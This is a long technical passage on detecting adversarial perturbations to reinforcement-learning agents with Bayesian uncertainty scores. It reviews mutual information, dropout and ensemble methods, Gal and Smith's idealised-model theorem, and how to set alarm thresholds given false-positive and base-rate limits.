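| All (0.05, 0.95) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |

The top three rows have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore the same predictive entropy. In the top row, the networks agree that the actions are equally good, so a detector has nothing to report. In the second row, the networks disagree, and mutual information rises to 0.280. Each action's probability has a variance of 0.125 in that row, and the two variances add up to 0.25, so Smith and Gal's approximation is close to the mutual information here.

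The bottom row matters most for security. All four networks strongly prefer the second action, so mutual information and the variation ratio are zero, and even predictive entropy is low. These values would be the same even if the second action were disastrous. The score measures only how much the sampled networks disagree, so an attack that changes all their outputs in the same way will not raise it.

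Attacks may lower mutual information even if their designers don't intend it. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so any perturbation that makes the averaged output confident also keeps mutual information low. Smith and Gal point out that raising the probability of a wrong answer has this effect. On photographs of cats and dogs, their classifier was often more confident about attacked images than about clean ones, so an alarm triggered by high entropy would have flagged the wrong images.

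Subtracting expected entropy helps separate ambiguous images from strange ones. Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced an overlay unlike any training image, while averaging the compressed codes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, produced something that looked like a single ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both. Mutual information peaked clearly for the overlay but stayed roughly constant as the blended codes turned one digit into the other.

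### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a model has no information about the probability of one of two outcomes and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its mutual information is only 0.19 nats. If the model has narrowed the probability to exactly 0 or exactly 1, each equally likely, it has more information, but its mutual information rises to the maximum of 0.69 nats.

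This matters less for a detector, which is meant to flag conflict anyway. A related weakness is more serious. In the third row of the table, the networks split evenly over which action to take, but mutual information is only 0.020 because none of them strongly favors one action. An attack that flips a close decision could produce such a frame. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the same problem for classifiers whose sampled outputs are spread out but distinct.

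Pairwise measures compare the sampled networks with one another instead of with their average. One such measure, the average KL divergence over all pairs, is more sensitive to disagreement, but it has no upper limit and becomes unstable when a network gives some action almost no probability. For example, if one network gives an action a probability of 0.1 and another gives it one in a million, the pairwise score is 0.29. Lowering the second probability to one in a trillion raises the score to 0.64, although the agent would behave no differently. Mutual information stays at 0.036. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative with an upper limit, avoids this instability. Gillis and Trappenberg say that which measure best detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the ensemble and on how the inputs differ from the training data.

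Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them random polygons. Total uncertainty rose, as it should. But almost all of the increase was epistemic under a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one trained set of weights, whereas both parts rose under an ensemble. *Position* (2025), an article about uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which aleatoric scores detected out-of-distribution images about as well as epistemic ones. In some tests on attacked classifiers, epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. A defender therefore has reason to record both parts and compare them on real frames before choosing a score.

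### Scores from Q-values

For a DQN, the simplest score is the variance of the chosen action's Q-value across the samples:

$$u(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q_t(x,a^*)-\bar Q(x,a^*)\big)^2,$$

where $a^*$ is the action the agent takes and $\bar Q$ is the average of the samples. If four networks value the action at 5.2, 4.8, 5.1 and 4.9, the score is 0.025. This is an epistemic measure, since it uses only the differences between networks.

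The variance is in squared units of the game's score, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. A threshold chosen for one game is therefore meaningless in another. Within one game, frames with high Q-values may also get high uncertainty scores, as the one-weight dropout example suggested. A defender could divide each frame's variance by the usual variance of clean frames with similar Q-values, but would need enough clean frames across the range of Q-values to estimate it.

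Q-values can be converted to probabilities with a softmax function, as attackers do to obtain a gradient, but the score still depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose one sampled network assigns two actions Q-values of 5 and 4, and another assigns them 4 and 5. After the softmax, the mutual information is 0.11 nats. It would be 0.69 with rewards ten times larger and 0.001 with rewards ten times smaller, even though the networks disagree about the same choice in each case. The designer can divide the Q-values by a constant, called a temperature, before the softmax, but that constant then determines much of the score.

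Sampled networks can assign different values to the actions and still rank them identically, so the variance of the gap in value between the best and second-best actions would be more relevant to the agent's behaviour.

### Ties, random policies and sampling noise

When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, such as 5.00 and 5.01, tiny differences in the weights between samples can change which action ranks higher. The variation ratio may then approach 0.5 on a clean frame, even though either action would be fine. Mutual information stays low on such frames as long as the action probabilities are similar across samples.

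Policies that choose actions at random cause similar problems for predictive entropy. PPO often includes an entropy bonus to keep the agent exploring, and the resulting policy may spread its probability widely even on familiar frames. In principle, mutual information subtracts this shared randomness. But *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators perform near chance when aleatoric uncertainty is nontrivial. If that also holds for agents, a highly random policy will be a poor basis for a detector.

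The score also varies by chance, because it depends on which networks the system samples. If the sampled Q-values follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the estimated variance with $T$ samples is $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$ times the true variance, or 47% of it with 10 samples and 16% with 80. Two identical frames can therefore get quite different scores. Reusing the same dropout masks for every frame would remove this variation but would also give an attacker a fixed set of networks to target.

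### Separating the two uncertainties in agents

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added uncertainty estimates to DQN agents in four ways. Two of them, MC dropout and an ensemble, use sampled networks. Each sample $t$ predicts both a mean return $\mu_t$ for an action and a variance $\sigma_t^2$, which represents the randomness of the return itself. The two uncertainties are then

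$$u_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2,\qquad u_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t^2 .$$

An ordinary DQN has no output for $\sigma_t^2$, so it can estimate only the epistemic part. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes how to compute both parts for networks that predict the distribution of returns as a set of quantiles. Epistemic uncertainty is then the variance of each quantile across the ensemble, averaged over the quantiles. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the quantiles after each is averaged over the ensemble.

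Charpentier and colleagues' other two methods need only one pass. Deep kernel learning turns the state into features and bases its uncertainty on their distance from a set of learned reference points. It gives a single uncertainty without separating the two parts. A posterior network (PostNet) estimates how densely the training data cover the region around the features, and reverts to a vague prior where the data are sparse.

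Charpentier and colleagues tested these agents on three small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and its input is four numbers rather than an image. Dropout and the ensemble each used 80 samples. To test detection, they replaced the state with pure random noise and measured the AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate over all thresholds. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deep kernel learning and PostNet scored very high, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly.

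This was an easy test. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each number, but a CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. About four in five of the noise states would therefore lie outside the range the agent can encounter, and a simple range check would catch them. The two sampling methods failed even here, which suggests they may also miss subtler changes.

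Another CartPole experiment multiplied the true state by $1+x$, where $x$ was random noise of increasing strength. All the agents earned less reward as the noise grew. Deep kernel learning and PostNet consistently gave the perturbed states higher epistemic uncertainty, but dropout and the ensemble did not do so reliably. Agents that chose actions by sampling from their epistemic uncertainty coped better with the noise than agents that sampled from their aleatoric uncertainty, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty had some practical value.

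None of this noise was adversarial. The theory behind the two better methods is also of limited use for attacks, because it guarantees high uncertainty only as the input grows without limit, while an attacker keeps the change small. A small perturbation might still move the features far enough to be detected, but the CartPole results cannot show whether this happens with images.

Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same two formulas to a PPO agent steering a simulated robot among people. Its policy outputs a normal distribution over headings and speeds. PPO normally learns one variance for all observations, so they added a layer that predicts the variance from each observation, allowing it to be higher in more uncertain situations. They added random noise to the observations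 and measured how much epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose per unit of noise, relative to their levels without noise. For the robot's heading, epistemic uncertainty rose by 2.00 with dropout and 0.18 with an ensemble, while aleatoric uncertainty rose by 0.57 with dropout and 0.28 with an ensemble.

Here dropout was far more sensitive to noise than the ensemble, but Flögel and colleagues found that this depended on a well-chosen dropout rate. They trained with a rate of 0.1 and estimated uncertainty with a rate of 0.5. They added the noise to create aleatoric uncertainty, but under dropout the epistemic uncertainty responded more strongly. They attribute this to noisy observations also being partly unfamiliar, since the agent had trained only in a very simple setting.

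They also measured the variance of the network's internal features and found that it could be high even when uncertainty about the robot's action was low. A score computed from the outputs would not reflect that variance, so it would avoid a false alarm when the variance is harmless but miss an attack that leaves the samples agreeing on the wrong action.

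## Why a perturbed frame might raise the score, and why it might not

A detector based on disagreement works only if attacks make the sampled networks disagree more. The usual reason to expect this is a hypothesis about where attacked images lie.

An Atari observation is a point in a space of 28,224 dimensions, one for each number it contains. Most points in this space look like static. Pong's frames depend on little more than the ball, the paddles and the score, so they lie on a thin, curved surface in this space, called the data manifold. The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial perturbations push an image off this surface, into regions where training did not constrain the network's output. If the sampled networks agree near their training data and diverge elsewhere, their disagreement indicates how far a frame lies from the surface. Smith and Gal proposed using uncertainty in place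 of this distance because the distance is hard to measure. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to visual similarity, and models of image density are difficult to scale up.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric argument for the hypothesis. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface, the loss is flat along it, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. A gradient-based attack on such a network therefore starts by leaving the surface. Real networks only approximate this condition because they learn from limited data.

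### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith (2018) turned the hypothesis into a theorem about two-class classifiers in a companion paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. Let $\bar p(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ belongs to class 1, averaged over the posterior, and suppose it varies continuously with $x$. A prediction is confident if $\bar p>1-\eta$ or $\bar p<\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.1. An adversarial example is either an image far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a slightly perturbed image that gets a confident prediction of a different class from the original.

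An "idealised" Bayesian network meets two conditions:

- **Invariance.** If a transformation never changes the correct label, such as shifting a digit sideways, it must not change the network's output either. Every sampled network must also give probability 1 to the correct label of each training image. The proof can then treat all transformed copies of the training images as training images too.
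- **Uncertainty away from the data.** Outside small balls around these images, mutual information must exceed $H(\eta)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. For $\eta=0.1$ this is 0.325 nats.

The proof has four steps:

1. All the sampled networks are certain of the right label at a training image $x$, so their average $\bar p(x)$ is exactly 0 or 1.
2. Because $\bar p$ is continuous, there is a ball around $x$ in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same label.
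3. Outside all the balls, mutual information exceeds $H(\eta)$. Predictive entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so it exceeds $H(\eta)$ too, and $\bar p$ must lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. The prediction is not confident.
4. Every image is therefore either inside a ball, where it gets the label of a nearby training image, or outside, where the model gives no confident answer.

The argument depends mainly on the uncertainty condition, which nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that an idealised network exists, and if the conditions are taken literally, none can. At the edge of a ball, continuity keeps $\bar p$ at or beyond the confidence limit, so its entropy is at most $H(\eta)$. Mutual information cannot exceed that entropy, yet the condition requires it to be higher than $H(\eta)$ there. A small fix is to let uncertainty build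 up across a thin shell around each ball, with the prediction in that shell still favouring the right class.

The invariance condition rules out a model that avoids all confident mistakes by rejecting every image it had not seen in training. Used as a detector, such a model would raise an alarm on nearly every clean frame. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with a data set that Gilmer and colleagues built from two concentric spheres, one for each class. An ordinary network trained on 50 million points still made mistakes on the spheres themselves, so adversarial examples do not have to lie off the data manifold. A rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere to cover the rest. The off-manifold hypothesis therefore depends on the network having learned the right invariances.

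### The digit experiment

To test these ideas, Gal and Smith needed images whose true density they could calculate. They trained a variational autoencoder to compress each image of a handwritten digit into a code of two numbers. They kept the codes for the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small normal distribution on each code, and generated 5,000 training images by sampling from the mixture and decoding the samples. They could then estimate the density of any image under this process.

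Two of their results fit the hypothesis. When they attacked an ordinary classifier, the density of the images fell on average as the perturbation grew, even while the images still looked like the originals. When they sampled a Bayesian classifier with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, its uncertainty, measured by mutual information, was strongly correlated with density across a grid of decoded images and was higher where the density was lower.

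They also attacked both classifiers with a multi-step momentum method and compared the results with those from random noise of the same size. Entropies are in nats.

| Classifier and size limit | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
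| Ordinary network, 0.1 | 52% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary network, 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 |

At the larger limit, the attack fooled the ordinary network almost every time and left it very confident. The Bayesian classifier resisted the attack far better and remained uncertain. But it was nearly as uncertain about noisy images as about attacked ones, and noise changed its labels much more often than it changed the ordinary network's. An operator could infer from high entropy that something was wrong with an image, but not that somebody had attacked it.

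The attack was also weaker than it could have been because it drew only one new network for each gradient. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the averaged prediction instead, and used 10 posterior samples at every step. On ordinary handwritten digits, 40 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.3 cut the accuracy of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classifier from 99.3% to 0.6%. The larger limit explains some of the difference from Gal and Smith's result, but accurate sampling alone does not protect a classifier.

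### Whether exact inference gives the right uncertainty

Bortolussi and colleagues' theory suggests why sampled networks might disagree off the surface. They show that for any very wide network that fits the data, another fits equally well but has the opposite gradient off the surface at a given point. Suppose two such networks both output 2 for a clean frame, but moving off the surface changes one output by +3 per unit of distance and the other by −3. After a step of 0.1, the outputs are 2.3 and 1.7. Their average is still 2, but their variance has risen from 0 to 0.09.

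Bortolussi and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks and an exact posterior, these gradients average to zero if the data manifold is a flat subspace, but their variance generally does not. This would help a detector, because an attack could fool the single ordinary network that chooses the actions while making the sampled networks' outputs diverge, which would raise the score.

But game frames do not form a flat subspace. Averaging two Pong frames produces a picture with two faint balls, which the game would never show. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, but their proof does not cover them. Their experimental support has also weakened. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code, the accuracy of a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classifier under PGD fell from the published 97% to about 2%. One of the errors was that very large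 outputs caused numerical overflow, which made the gradient zero for many images and gave the attack no direction to follow. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theory.

A more basic problem is that Bayesian inference does not have to produce high uncertainty away from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model with only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. Data from one small region can rule out one of them, and the model is then certain about every input, however far it is from the data.

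Real networks have far more candidates, but the architecture and the prior still determine how they behave off the surface. A Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel does behave as the hypothesis requires. It treats inputs as related only when they are close together, so its uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near data. D'Angelo and Henning found no such link between uncertainty and data density in infinitely wide networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The usual Atari network uses these units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave similar results for networks of ordinary width, so the infinite-width analysis is probably a fair guide.

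They also trained exact models of this kind to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The genuine test digit with the highest uncertainty scored far above the picture of clothing with the lowest, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. This comparison uses only the two extremes, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation can reduce uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. A model that assumes its data are periodic can predict well far outside the range of its training data, and it will be confident there. Similarly, an agent that generalises well to new situations may give low scores to unfamiliar frames.

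### What the approximations lose

The approximations that practical detectors use can remove uncertainty that exact inference would keep. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that when dropout is not applied to the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. They proved a similar but weaker limit, along certain lines in input space, for networks with independent normal weights, the type that Bayes by Backprop trains. When the training data formed two clusters, both approximations were as confident between the clusters as at the data, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was much less certain there.

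The dropout argument also applies to a deep agent whose randomness comes only at the end. If dropout at rate $p$ acts on the final features $\phi_i(x)$, and $w_{a,i}$ are the weights for action $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Q(x,a)]=p(1-p)\sum_i w_{a,i}^2\,\phi_i(x)^2 .$$

This is convex in the features, as is the variance $\phi(x)^\top C_a\,\phi(x)$ of a Bayesian last layer. Suppose a perturbation moves a frame's features in a straight line towards those of another familiar frame. For any given action, the variance cannot exceed the larger of the two frames' variances. If both are low, the score stays low along the whole line.

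In principle, more random layers remove this limit. Foong and colleagues proved that networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but training often failed to find a good approximation. Both methods were often about ten times too confident between the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a solution with the right uncertainty, it removed that uncertainty. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging example, in which a network with three hidden layers and independent normal weights showed significant uncertainty between the clusters, though still less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. All these examples have few inputs, and none involves images.

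Smith and Gal looked for similar gaps in an image classifier. They compressed handwritten digits to two-number codes, decoded images from points across this two-dimensional space, and measured a dropout classifier's mutual information on each image. The values were reasonable near the training digits, but farther away there were "holes" where the classifier was confident even though the images were nonsense. For example, it classified one meaningless shape as a 2 with high confidence.

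Gal and Smith found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was still uncertain about images for which dropout's mutual information was zero. They also used the holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attack decodes the points on the map that are furthest from any training image but where the classifier has low uncertainty. It produced confidently classified nonsense in 76% of attempts, compared with 60% for an FGSM-type attack, though they generated only 15 images.

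The map shows that low mutual information is not evidence that an image is familiar. But it covers only images that the decoder can produce, a tiny part of image space, and its holes are far from the data, so it does not show that a small change to a clean image will move it into a hole.

### Sampled networks that fail together

Smith and Gal attribute the holes partly to how these approximations are trained. Training minimises a KL divergence that heavily penalises $q$ for including weights that are very unlikely under the posterior, but hardly penalises it for leaving out plausible ones. The approximation therefore tends to concentrate around one good solution, even when there are many others.

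In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) sampled image classifiers around a trained solution in four ways, including dropout and normal distributions over the weights, and counted how often their predictions differed from the original network's. They compared these samples with networks trained separately from different random starting weights. At similar accuracy, the predictions of the separately trained networks differed much more. The gap was larger for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

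Networks sampled around one solution share most of their learned features, so a perturbation that exploits those features affects them all. Suppose an agent's preferred action leads the next best by about 0.5 in every sampled network, and a perturbation reduces that lead by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across the networks. The preferred action changes in nearly all of them, but the perturbation adds only about 0.0025 to the variance of the lead.

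*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that networks trained from different random seeds behaved similarly on familiar images but very differently on unfamiliar ones, which makes any single network an unreliable detector. A dropout agent retrained with a new seed could therefore score the same strange frames differently, even if it played equally well.

Gal and Smith found that an ensemble of separately trained dropout networks filled some of the holes. With four networks, the success rate of the momentum attack at a limit of 0.1 fell from 37% to 26%. But separate training does not make errors independent. Huang and colleagues' attacks on Atari agents often worked on agents other than the one they were computed for.

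### From images to agents

These arguments concern classifiers with a fixed set of training images. An agent trains on the states its policy visits, and some genuine states are very rare among them. Suppose one situation arises in 1% of frames and another in one frame per 100,000. A memory of a million frames contains about 10,000 examples of the common situation and 10 of the rare one. If each situation activates its own feature in a Bayesian last layer, and the noise and prior variances are both 1, the variance for the rare situation is about 900 times as high, so the detector would treat a genuine frame as strange.

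Unfamiliar clean frames are especially likely after an attack. An agent that wins nearly every point in Pong rarely sees what follows a lost one. If an attack makes it miss the ball, the next clean frames may be unfamiliar and trigger an alarm, even if the attacked frame did not. That alarm could still be useful, but it would flag the wrong frames after the damage was done.

The invariance condition is also harder for an agent to meet than for a classifier. A classifier can learn to ignore a slight shift in a handwritten digit because the label stays the same, but a slight shift of the ball in Pong can change the right action. Agents therefore have fewer invariances to extend their training data, and an attacker can imitate the small differences that a good agent must respond to.

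The last step of Gal and Smith's proof does not hold for agents. A perturbation might move an image from the small region around one training image into the region around another with a different label. In the proof, the new label then counts as correct, which is reasonable for digits, since an image almost identical to a genuine 4 is a 4. For an agent, the right action depends on the true state of the game and not only on the picture. If an attacker replaces the current frame with a genuine frame showing the ball lower down, every sampled network may output the same action, even though it is wrong for the ball's real position. The replacement frame is familiar, so there is no reason for uncertainty to be high, even with an ideal posterior.

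An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon=0.01$ cannot redraw a ball, but only needs to make the network respond as if the ball had moved, by shifting its internal features towards those of another familiar state. When only the last layer is random, the convexity result above shows that the score can stay low throughout this shift.

### Average rises, separation and guarantees

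The claim that uncertainty detects attacks can mean three things. The weakest is that attacks raise the uncertainty score on average. Rawat and colleagues found that Bayesian classifiers were uncertain about attacked images, but the classifiers behaved similarly on images with random noise. Whether the average rises also depends on the attack. With most of the methods Feng and colleagues tested, images altered by PGD attacks that aimed only to change the label had lower uncertainty than clean images.

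Saying that the score separates attacked frames from clean ones is a stronger claim than saying that attacks raise its average. A rise in the average can be statistically clear but too small to detect attacks reliably. Suppose scores on clean and attacked frames follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the attack raises the mean by half a standard deviation. With 10,000 frames of each kind, the difference would be about 35 times its standard error. But the AUC would be only 0.64, and a threshold that flagged 1% of clean frames would catch about 3% of attacked ones. To catch 75% at the same false positive rate, the attack would have to raise the mean by three standard deviations. Smith and Gal measured this kind of separation on photographs of cats and dogs, but such a result applies only to the attacks tested.

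A security guarantee has to cover every perturbation that the attacker is allowed to make. If $a(x)$ is the agent's action, $u(x)$ the score and $\tau$ the threshold, the requirement for each clean frame is

$$\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon:\qquad a(x+\delta)=a(x)\ \text{ or }\ u(x+\delta)>\tau .$$

Gal and Smith prove a claim this strong, but only for idealised classifiers. Testing individual attacks can disprove such a claim but can't prove it. With 8-bit images and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an attacker can raise or lower each pixel by up to two brightness levels. That gives five choices for each of 28,224 numbers, or about $10^{19{,}728}$ possible observations from a single frame. The attacker needs only one that changes the action and keeps the score below the threshold.

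## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to an alarm

To turn an uncertainty score into an alarm, somebody has to choose a threshold $\tau$. The procedure needs only the trained agent and a supply of clean episodes:

1. Freeze the agent and the Bayesian network that scores its frames.
2. Run the agent on clean episodes that played no part in fitting the network, and record the score $u(x)$ of every frame.
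3. Set $\tau$ at a high quantile of these scores, such as the 99th percentile, or at their mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations.
4. In use, compute the score of each new frame and raise an alarm if $u(x)>\tau$.

The episodes in step 2 should be new because the sampled networks' outputs tend to differ less on frames from their training data. Reusing those frames would make the threshold too low.

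A threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on clean frames flags about 1% of those frames, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the threshold is instead set as a number of standard deviations above the mean, the false positive rate depends on that shape. A threshold of three standard deviations flags 0.13% of clean frames if the scores follow a normal distribution, but 1.8% if they follow an exponential one. The quantile is the safer choice because variance and mutual information cannot be negative and are often close to zero, so their distributions are likely to have a long upper tail.

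*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) calibrated fifteen detectors for agents in six simulated environments, setting most thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from 20 clean episodes. On new clean episodes, fourteen of the fifteen detectors flagged between 4.7% and 5.1% of steps, close to the intended 5%.

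The procedure needs no attacked frames because the false positive rate depends only on clean scores. This helps because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect, and a threshold tuned on FGSM frames might not suit other attacks. For a similar reason, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets a threshold for robot policies using only scores from successful runs. But clean frames can't be used to predict how many attacked frames will exceed the threshold, so the defender has to choose a false positive rate without knowing the true positive rate that will result.

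### What the usual measures hide

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | Share of attacked frames that raise an alarm | The number of false alarms, and whether the missed frames were the harmful ones |
| False positive rate | Share of clean frames that raise an alarm | How many alarms this means per minute, and whether they come in bursts |
| Precision | Share of alarms that come from attacked frames | Attacks that raised no alarm, and how far the figure depends on how common attacks are |
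| AUC | Chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one | Performance at the particular threshold in use |

A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice. Suppose 10% of clean frames score above every attacked frame, and the other 90% score below every attacked frame. The AUC is 0.9, but a threshold that flags only 1% of clean frames is above the scores of all the attacked frames, so it detects none of them.

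*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier comparison of eight detectors, had a similar result. The agent was landing a simulated spacecraft, and the detectors had to notice nine kinds of sensor fault, control fault and change in the physics. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, predicted the next state and scored the prediction error. It took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, and only 334 steps of the episode remained when the fault began. A detector based on statistics of recent observations had a lower AUC, 0.839, but needed only 49 steps. The prediction detector was slow because its threshold was the highest score on the clean validation data. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the same type of detector took 12.5 steps in the later six-environment study, though the mix of faults was also different.

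### UBOOD

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets a threshold for agents that estimate Q-values. Its framework, UBOOD, treats detection as one-class classification, in which the classifier has examples of only one class (here, situations met in training) and rejects inputs that score too high. The score is the epistemic uncertainty of the chosen action's Q-value. The threshold is the mean score on training situations plus one standard deviation, and it is recalculated during training.

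Neither of the two test environments gave the agent camera images. The first was a 12 by 4 grid with two rooms, where the agent always started on the left during training and had to reach a goal on the right. Seven altered versions moved the starting area right and the goal area left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped places. The second was a spacecraft-landing task in which the landing pad moved step by step from the upper left to the lower right. The small networks had two fully connected layers of 64 units.

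Results depended heavily on how the network estimated its uncertainty. With ten bootstrapped heads, detection generally improved as the environment moved further from the training version. Heads with randomised priors achieved the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.903, on the most altered landing task. Concrete dropout gave erratic scores with no clear relation to the size of the change, and raising the number of passes from 40 to 80 helped only a little. In the grid, the gap between uncertainty about familiar and altered versions grew during training for the bootstrapped network but not for the dropout network.

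The F1 score of 0.903 is less impressive given that a detector that flags everything would get 0.67 if familiar and unfamiliar samples were equally common. The threshold is also low enough that it would flag about 16% of familiar situations if scores were normally distributed. The altered versions were new layouts, not small changes computed to mislead the agent, so the results support uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar situations more than as a sign of attack.

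### Rare attacks and low false positive rates

An Atari agent that acts on every fourth image makes 15 decisions a second, or 900 a minute. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about nine false alarms a minute. UBOOD's estimated rate of 16% would produce more than two a second.

Whether an operator can trust an alarm also depends on the base rate $b$, the share of frames that somebody has attacked:

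$$\text{precision}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot b}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot b+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-b)},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose the detector flags 90% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones. If half the frames are attacked, as in many test sets, precision is $0.45/(0.45+0.005)$, or about 99%. If one frame in a thousand is attacked, it is $0.0009/(0.0009+0.00999)$, or about 8%, and roughly eleven alarms in twelve are false. The detector is the same in both cases. For even half the alarms to be genuine at the lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To get only one false alarm an hour, it would have to be about 0.002%.

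Detectors for agents have often been far from such rates. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) tested prediction-error detectors in seven simulated control tasks. The average detection delay was about five to seven steps, but the detectors raised false alarms on roughly 10% of clean steps. Danesh and Fern considered this false alarm rate too high for practical use and said it needed to fall by orders of magnitude.

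Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) measured how well mutual information separates familiar from unfamiliar images when the false positive rate must stay below 1%. They calculated the area under only that part of the ROC curve and rescaled it so that 0.5 is still chance and 1 is perfect. Their standard detector was an ensemble of five convolutional networks with ten dropout passes each, giving 50 samples per image. The deep ensemble in the table has five networks and no dropout at test time.

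| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Dropout ensemble | Deep ensemble | Ensemble with uncertainty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Small photographs | Random noise | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
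| Large photographs | Random noise | 0.67 | – | 0.91 |

The dropout ensemble was nearly perfect for some dataset pairs, but when trained on digits, it caught only roughly one in ten pure-noise images at false positive rates below about 1%. It detected noise well at higher false positive rates, so an ordinary AUC would barely reflect this failure.

The last column shows results for the remedy that Everett and colleagues proposed. During training, they perturbed images in the direction that lowers mutual information, then penalised the ensemble unless its mutual information rose in proportion to the size of the perturbation. This helped in most cases, though not in telling small photographs from house numbers, and it reduced classification accuracy by 5% on the small photographs and 7% on the large ones. All these unfamiliar images differ obviously from the training images, so a detector that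 misses them at a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to do better on perturbations too small to see.

### Using more than one frame

Waiting for several high scores in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if frames were independent, because consecutive observations share three of their four images and the game changes little from one to the next. With independent frames and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be one in a million, or about one every 18 hours at 15 decisions a second. Suppose instead that after a false alarm the next clean frame has an 80% chance of causing another. The probability of three in a row is then $0.01\times0.8\times0.8$, or 0.64%, so requiring three high scores removes only about a third of the flagged frames.

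Correlation also makes the calibration frames less informative than the same number of independent frames. Twenty episodes may contain 20,000 frames but only a handful of rare situations. A defender therefore needs many different episodes rather than a few long ones.

Averaging the score over recent frames reduces sampling noise. If each frame gets ten fresh samples, averaging over 20 similar frames cuts the random error in the variance from 47% to about 11%. Averaging does not help when a clean situation is unusual, because the true score then stays high throughout the window.

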